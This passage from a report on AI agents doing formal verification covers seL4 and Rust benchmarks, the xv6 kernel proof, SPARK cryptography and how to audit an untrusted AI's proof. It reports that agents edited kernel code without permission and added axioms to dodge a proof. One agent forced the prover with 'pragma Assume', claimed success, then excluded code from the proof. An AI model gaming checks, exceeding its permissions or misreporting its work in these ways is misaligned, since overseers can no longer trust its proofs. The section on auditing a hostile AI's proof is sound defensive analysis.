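| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 849 Rust tasks | 81% | no, different proof tool |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75 concurrent Rust tasks | 75–85% | no, partial proofs to repair |
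| Ribeiro and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 whole modules | 29–47% | only with the row above |

Selene's success rate depends heavily on the choice of theorems and model. With GPT-4o, it proved 5.6% of the theorems in He and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues say its developers reported 27% on 340 theorems with GPT-4. When Ahn and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it with GPT-4.1, it proved 38.5% of their first 200 theorems.

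seL4's proofs are public, so a language model may have seen the answers during training. He and colleagues found that their system's proofs differ substantially from the human ones, especially when they are long. In one case it wrote 29 steps where the human proof has a single compound command. About 94% of AutoReal's proofs also differ from the originals. This makes copying unlikely, but a model could still have learned which lemmas to use from the original proof.

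For the small models, a better argument is that they proved almost nothing before the researchers trained them on seL4. Mistral-7B proved no theorems even with the search, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B proved one of 105. However, two of FVEL's three evaluation sets are random samples, so the extra training data may include theorems very similar to the test theorems. seL4 also has separate proofs for several processor architectures, which probably contain near-copies of each other's theorems. The system still proved about 70% of the third set, which comes from parts of the project that the training data excludes.

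Atmosphere provides the best check on whether the larger models had memorised the answers. Its code wasn't public until November 2025, after the release of every model in the VeruSAGE tests. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the Atmosphere tasks, slightly more than its overall average, so memorisation can't explain its success there. VerusWeave has no such control. Ribeiro and colleagues blocked web searches, but the agents' models may have seen the public code in training.

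The benchmarks also omit part of an engineer's work, because somebody has already designed the code, stated the theorem correctly and divided the proof into lemmas. The lemmas may matter less than one would expect. When Yang and colleagues removed the human-written helper lemmas from 34 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 20 of them instead of 22. However, this small trial covered a data parser and a storage system, not a kernel.

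It also helps a model to have everything a proof needs in one file. When Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the whole Atmosphere project for two tasks it had already solved, it finished one. The other attempt ran for an hour and cost more than $40 before the agent reached its usage limit.

Counting every theorem equally favours systems that are good at easy ones. The proofs AutoReal found have about two steps on average. VeruSAGE-Bench leaves out functions that Verus can prove without hints, but a three-line proof still counts as much as one that took an expert days.

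Newer models would probably score higher on seL4 than those tested so far. The researchers used the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only on Rust code. The seL4 results come from small models or from GPT-4.1 and older ones, with two exceptions. He and colleagues gave a single theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and in a trial on 200 theorems, DeepSeek v3.2 proved 52% with the tree search, retrieved examples and Sledgehammer, but no special training.

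The VeruSAGE results suggest that a strong model might do better with free use of Isabelle than inside a search procedure designed for a small model. This is a question that He and colleagues leave for future work, and they cite cost as a reason for using small models. Their tree search cost about $4.10 per theorem with DeepSeek or GPT-4o. At that price, running it on all 3,044 theorems in FVEL's evaluation sets would cost about $12,500, which is little compared with the person-years spent on seL4's proofs.

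## AI agents verifying whole systems, and the limits of scale

Proof benchmarks give a model an already stated theorem to prove. In 2026, several researchers asked AI agents to verify whole programs, which also involves writing specifications and choosing invariants. The largest result is a proof of xv6, the small Unix-like teaching system that Hyperkernel's developers had used as a starting point. For *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. The agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of code for the proof assistant Rocq. The paper first appeared in September 2026, and an October revision strengthened the theorem.

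### What the xv6 theorem guarantees

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs processes on several cores and includes a file system, pipes and device drivers. Like the Linux kernel under a container, it has to stop hostile processes from corrupting the kernel or each other.

The main theorem is about the console, where a user types commands and reads the results. If the user types "echo hello world", the console can show only "hello world" or one of a few error messages, for example because memory ran out. If h is the history of console input and output, the theorem has the form

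expected(h) ⇒ legal(h).

Here expected(h) means the user typed only commands the theorem covers, and legal(h) means the console showed only output that those commands allow. Users can combine the commands with files and pipes, and saved files must survive power failures.

This short statement depends on nearly everything in the system. The kernel has to boot, set up page tables, load the right programs from disk and switch between processes correctly, or the console could show something else. If the user types a command outside the theorem's scope, such as one that overwrites the shell, the guarantee about output no longer applies, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

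The most relevant command for sandboxes is seccomp, which runs an unverified program with six system calls blocked, including those for opening and deleting files. Such a program can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change a file only if it inherits an open reference to that file. Once the program starts, the theorem doesn't restrict console output until the next reboot, because the program could print a fake shell prompt.

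This guarantee relies on a proof about every possible user program. Whatever bytes the processor fetches as the next instruction, afterwards either the program is still in unprivileged mode and limited to its own memory, or the processor has entered the kernel at an address the kernel had set. Induction extends this to any number of instructions. The proof also revealed, unexpectedly, that a RISC-V user program can put its core to sleep. This is safe because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to change their invariant to allow it.

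### A model of the whole machine

The theorem is about the bytes of the finished kernel, so users don't have to trust the compiler, but the proof has to handle the compiler's optimizations. For example, xv6 finds a process's position in a table by dividing an address difference by 360, the size of one entry. The compiler replaces this slow division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication that has the effect of dividing by 45.

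The multiplication works because computer arithmetic wraps around. With 8-bit numbers, 45 × 165 = 7,425, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 256, so multiplying by 165 undoes multiplying by 45. For example, 90 × 165 = 14,850, which leaves a remainder of 2, and 90 ÷ 45 is also 2. The xv6 proof shows that the compiler's 64-bit version of this trick gives the right answer.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich modeled the processor using RISC-V International's specification in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The specification divides each instruction into smaller steps, such as reading one page-table entry, and other cores can act between any two of them. They added shared memory, power failures and several devices, including a disk controller that accesses memory directly. The xv6 proof covers the controller's reads and writes, whereas seL4's proof assumes that no device writes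 to memory directly.

The work exposed an error in the Sail specification. A RISC-V processor can mark a page-table entry to record that a program has used the page. In the specification, the processor wrote the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid. One core could delete an entry, as the toy hypervisor's unmap call does, and another could then restore it. A program could have kept access to a page that the kernel had already reassigned. The specification's developers agreed that it was an error.

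To deal with several cores, the proof uses the separation logic Iris, in which a core can own part of memory. Suppose a lock at address ℓ protects the toy hypervisor's tables, and T stands for ownership of those tables. The lock's invariant is

∃v. ℓ ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ T) ∨ v = 1).

While the lock is free, v is 0 and the invariant holds T. To acquire the lock, a core writes 1 to ℓ and reads the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 0, the core takes T and may change the tables; otherwise it tries again. Since only one core can hold T at a time, engineers can verify map on one core without considering the others. A general theorem extends such proofs to every interleaving.

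xv6 also allows interrupts while the kernel is handling a system call, and the call may resume on a different core. seL4 avoids most of this difficulty by checking for interrupts only at a few points.

### What the theorem leaves out

The xv6 proof has two gaps that would matter to an operator of AI sandboxes. It doesn't include noninterference, so it doesn't rule out leaks of information between processes. It also doesn't guarantee progress, so xv6 could stop responding without violating the theorem. xv6 still halts deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for records of files in use.

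The hardware model allows some reordering of memory accesses, but standard RISC-V allows more, so the theorem doesn't cover every RISC-V chip. The model also has no network card or GPU, and it lacks the hypervisor extension, which engineers would need to add before they could verify stage-2 tables this way.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked the model with 77 small tests on the emulator QEMU, and ran the applicable ones on a physical RISC-V board and a simulated chip. They found 35 discrepancies. In one of the more serious cases, the model's disk handled requests in order while QEMU's could reorder them, so they corrected the model and had to redo part of the driver's proof. They left another discrepancy in place. The model's cache of address translations has 64 entries in a fixed arrangement, so it discards some translations that QEMU keeps.

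### Time, cost and size

The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't report their own hours. If both had worked every day, the total would be 204 person-days, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's first proof. Their records, which are missing about 9% of the agents' sessions, contain 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day, with a median length of 13 words.

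In many prompts, the researchers only asked an agent to prove a particular function. In longer prompts, they often specified which abstraction to use, because agents were bad at choosing abstractions. For the file system, agents wrote specifications in terms of raw disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce files and directories. On several tasks, agents kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. In one such case, two other agents criticised the design over about ten rounds in a few hours, and the original agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

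The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several servers cost extra. The subscription price was low partly because the plans charged a flat rate. The agents processed 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of input, nearly all of which the service had already stored. At a metered price of 50 cents per million tokens, for example, the input alone would have cost about $87,000.

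Checking the whole development takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. An agent later translated it into Lean, which roughly halved its length and made checking about five times faster.

seL4's first proof needed about 24 lines per line of C. The equivalent figure for xv6 depends on what one counts:

| Files counted | Lines of Rocq | Lines per line of xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 1,597,440 | 240 |
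| Files that agents wrote | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| Agent-written files about the kernel only | 724,667 | 109 |

The xv6 proof is longer partly because it covers individual machine instructions, a file system and power failures. The agents also wrote out many steps that a person would leave to Rocq's search tools, because this made checking faster. At the pace of seL4's first proof, about 18,000 lines per person-year, writing 1.27 million lines would have taken about 70 person-years.

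### How wrong specifications came to light

The agents wrote a specification for each kernel function, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't audit them all closely. They relied on the specifications having to fit together. If function f calls g, the proof of f uses g's specification. If that specification guarantees too little, the proof of f fails, and if it guarantees more than g's code does, the proof of g fails. If it has an impossible precondition, no caller can satisfy it.

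This method caught a bug in the serial port's code. xv6 had two ways of sending text to the port, one for kernel messages and one for user programs. Agents proved each correct separately, but each proof required sole ownership of the port's output queue, so the top-level proof failed. Together, the two paths could in fact overflow the queue.

In all, the project exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One kernel bug resembled the unerased page in the toy hypervisor. xv6 didn't clear old instructions from the processor's cache before running a new program, so the program could execute code left by an earlier process.

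Nothing above the final theorem checks it in the same way. At one point, the theorem about crashes assumed that every reboot began with a fresh disk, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers noticed only when they asked whether the work was finished.

Agents also tried to get around proving a function called ialloc correct when they couldn't do it. On one attempt, an agent changed xv6's code, which the researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to update the official copy. On another, an agent added an axiom, which then appeared in an automatic report of the theorem's assumptions. The proof had been impossible because of a bug elsewhere in the file system.

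### Errors that survived 49,280 proof obligations

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a specification is weaker than its author thinks. At the German security company secunet, Philipp had agents write encryption and network software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada with an automatic prover called GNATprove. Some of the software runs directly on Muen, a separation kernel. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations, the individual conditions that the code must satisfy.

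This number is a poor measure of how strong the proofs are. For the hash functions, AES encryption and a few other components, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right result. For the network protocols and post-quantum encryption, it mainly showed that the code doesn't overflow, read out of bounds or use uninitialised data.

One error affected SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. Each side computes its keys from a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening messages, a letter X and a session identifier. The agent computed

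hash(K, X, H, session) instead of hash(K, H, X, session).

GNATprove accepted this because no annotation specified the order. The two sides still connected because the opening exchange doesn't use these keys. The error appeared only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

In FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme, the agent always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest of the scheme's parameter sets. The proofs and the tests for the smallest set all passed, and only the official tests for the larger sets revealed the error.

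The agent also bypassed the prover. When it couldn't prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it used a command called "pragma Assume" to make GNATprove accept them, then reported success. Philipp found this in review and forbade it, but the agent later used a different setting to exclude many pieces of code from the proof. He couldn't ban that setting because code that handles network sockets needs it, so he still relies on human review.

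He estimates that agents cut human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one comparison. A junior developer needed six weeks, about 240 hours, for a similar FrodoKEM implementation, while supervising the agent took about six hours. That gives a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 after including review and preparation of the agent's instructions.

### Less guidance from experts

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects without an expert to steer them. Thirteen projects were based on code in verification languages such as Dafny and Verus, and 30 on Python libraries. The researchers translated everything into Lean and fixed 2,705 specifications in advance. In the main test, agents had to write both the code and the proofs.

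The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 projects (63%), and ten were not solved by any agent, even when the researchers supplied the code. Agents had the most trouble with invariants that span several modules. They tried to prove each specification separately instead of building a library of lemmas that many proofs could share. They sometimes rewrote code to make one proof easier, which broke proofs in other modules. The xv6 project had a similar difficulty with abstractions, but two experts were available to correct it.

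Vero also lets agents challenge a specification. An agent can submit a machine-checked proof that the supplied code violates specification S, or that no code could satisfy it:

for every implementation I, S(I) is false.

These challenges exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't expose a specification that is too weak, because the supplied code satisfies it.

In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about agents that work with an expert. At Microsoft Research, they had agents build verified data structures, translate unverified code into a formal language and move existing proofs to new frameworks. The expert described each problem in ordinary language, reviewed the specifications and occasionally supplied a key invariant. Ioannidis and colleagues call their account anecdotal but conclude that agents are now useful in practice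 for this kind of work.

### The arithmetic of scale

Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of specification size comes from proofs that people wrote. Nobody knows whether it holds for agents. If it does, a specification of size n costs cn² for some constant c. Splitting it into k independent modules of equal size reduces the cost to

k × c(n/k)² = cn²/k.

Verifying a specification 100 times larger would therefore take 10,000 times the effort if done in one piece, but only 100 times the effort if the specification splits into 100 independent modules.

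Real modules interact, and 100 modules form 4,950 pairs. If verifying one module takes one unit of effort and each pair needed a joint argument taking a tenth of a unit, the total would rise from 100 units to 595. If each joint argument took a full unit, the total would be 5,050, about half the effort of verifying the system without splitting it.

KVM had 120,000 lines of code in 2020, about 18 times as many as xv6. With lines of code as a rough measure of specification size, the 102 days for xv6 scale to about five years for KVM if effort grows in proportion to size, and about 91 years if it grows with the square. Linux, at 32.4 million lines, is nearly 4,900 times the size of xv6. The $3,000 subscription bill for xv6 scales to about $15 million for Linux if cost grows in proportion to size, and $71 billion if it grows with the square. More agents could shorten the time, but only if the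 work divides well.

Linux is hard to verify one component at a time because its components share memory and privileges. A network driver runs in the same address space as KVM, so a stray write by the driver can change a guest's stage-2 tables. A proof about KVM would have to establish or assume that no loaded driver ever does this. On LionsOS, seL4 prevents such writes even if the driver is unverified.

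Modules can also depend on each other even when they all work correctly. In xv6, looking up a file's path may require cleaning up directories that another process is deleting. Each cleanup writes to a log of limited size, and a long path could require many. The lookup stays within its limit only because the other process has already logged the same blocks. A proof about lookup therefore has to include facts about deletion. Linux has many more such dependencies, and it often lets one core read data without a lock while another is changing it.

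### Which costs AI lowers

Agents clearly reduce the work of finding proofs, and the xv6 project is good evidence that they also reduce the work of repairing them. Any change to xv6's code could move functions to new addresses and break many proofs. The agents adapted the proofs to 26 new versions, changing about 118,000 lines of specification and proof. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took about 12 hours because the code had gained a new check, which also changed the specification.

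Agents may also reduce the need to redesign code for verification. Xv6 was not designed to be verified, yet Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs. But xv6 is short and written for students to read. A large commercial kernel may contain code that depends on undocumented assumptions, and engineers may find it easier to rewrite such code than to work out why it is correct.

Modelling devices will probably still take a lot of work. An agent can use Rocq to check whether a proof is correct, but it needs the device or its documentation to check whether a model is accurate. The xv6 models of the serial ports, interrupt controller and disk controller take 4,535 lines, and a model of a GPU would need far more.

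Specifications take little effort to write with an agent's help, but people still need to review them. The engineer has to decide what each party can observe and which information flows to allow, and those decisions are much more complicated for a commercial hypervisor than for xv6's console.

### The optimists and the sceptics

Optimists can point out that two people verified a multicore kernel with a file system in less than four months. Philipp argues that if even part of the saving he measured holds up, the question becomes whether developers can justify leaving verification out. A secure sandbox also would not require a proof of Linux, and most components of a system like LionsOS are much smaller than xv6.

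Sceptics can reply that few people are as well placed to direct such a project as Kaashoek and Zeldovich. Kaashoek co-created xv6, and both had spent years verifying file systems. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. On Vero, agents without such guidance often failed at the invariants that hold a large system together. The agents' underlying model had also probably learned from xv6 and many related proofs, which are public. The cost figures come from the people who ran the projects.

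These objections limit how well the xv6 result generalizes to other projects, but they don't weaken the theorem, because Rocq checked its proof and that check doesn't depend on who guided the agents. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect proofs of systems several times the size of xv6 when experts lead the work, but there is no comparable evidence for systems with millions of lines of code.

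### Auditing an untrusted AI's proof

Suppose an untrusted AI writes a hypervisor, its specification and its proof. The proof checker rejects invalid steps, but a hostile AI could choose a theorem that is true and useless. It could leave page contents out of the toy hypervisor's view(A, s), or prove isolation under an assumption that never holds.

A person therefore has to audit several things:

- **The theorem.** This includes every definition it depends on. For xv6's console theorem, Rocq identified 4,627 such lines, or 0.4% of what the agents wrote, plus about 21,000 lines of the Sail specification, which other people maintain.
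- **The assumptions.** The reviewer needs a list of all axioms, unfinished steps and code excluded from the proof. xv6's theorem uses three axioms.
- **The hardware model.** Tests on real machines can reveal where it is wrong.
- **The program.** The server has to run the same code that the proof describes.
- **The check.** The operator should run the checker on a clean copy, on a machine the AI can't change. Ye and colleagues do something similar by copying only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh project.

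The operator can also test the theorem by breaking the code on purpose. If an agent can still complete the proof after the operator removes the line in `map` that erases pages, the theorem doesn't protect the contents of those pages.

Other AI systems can help with the review, though they may make the same mistakes as the author. Philipp warns that an agent writing a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. He suggests that independent agents work from the same published standard. For a protocol such as SSH, a reviewer can compare the specification with that standard line by line. A new hypervisor may have no such document, so the reviewer has to work out everything a guest could observe, then check whether the AI has left out a register or a device.
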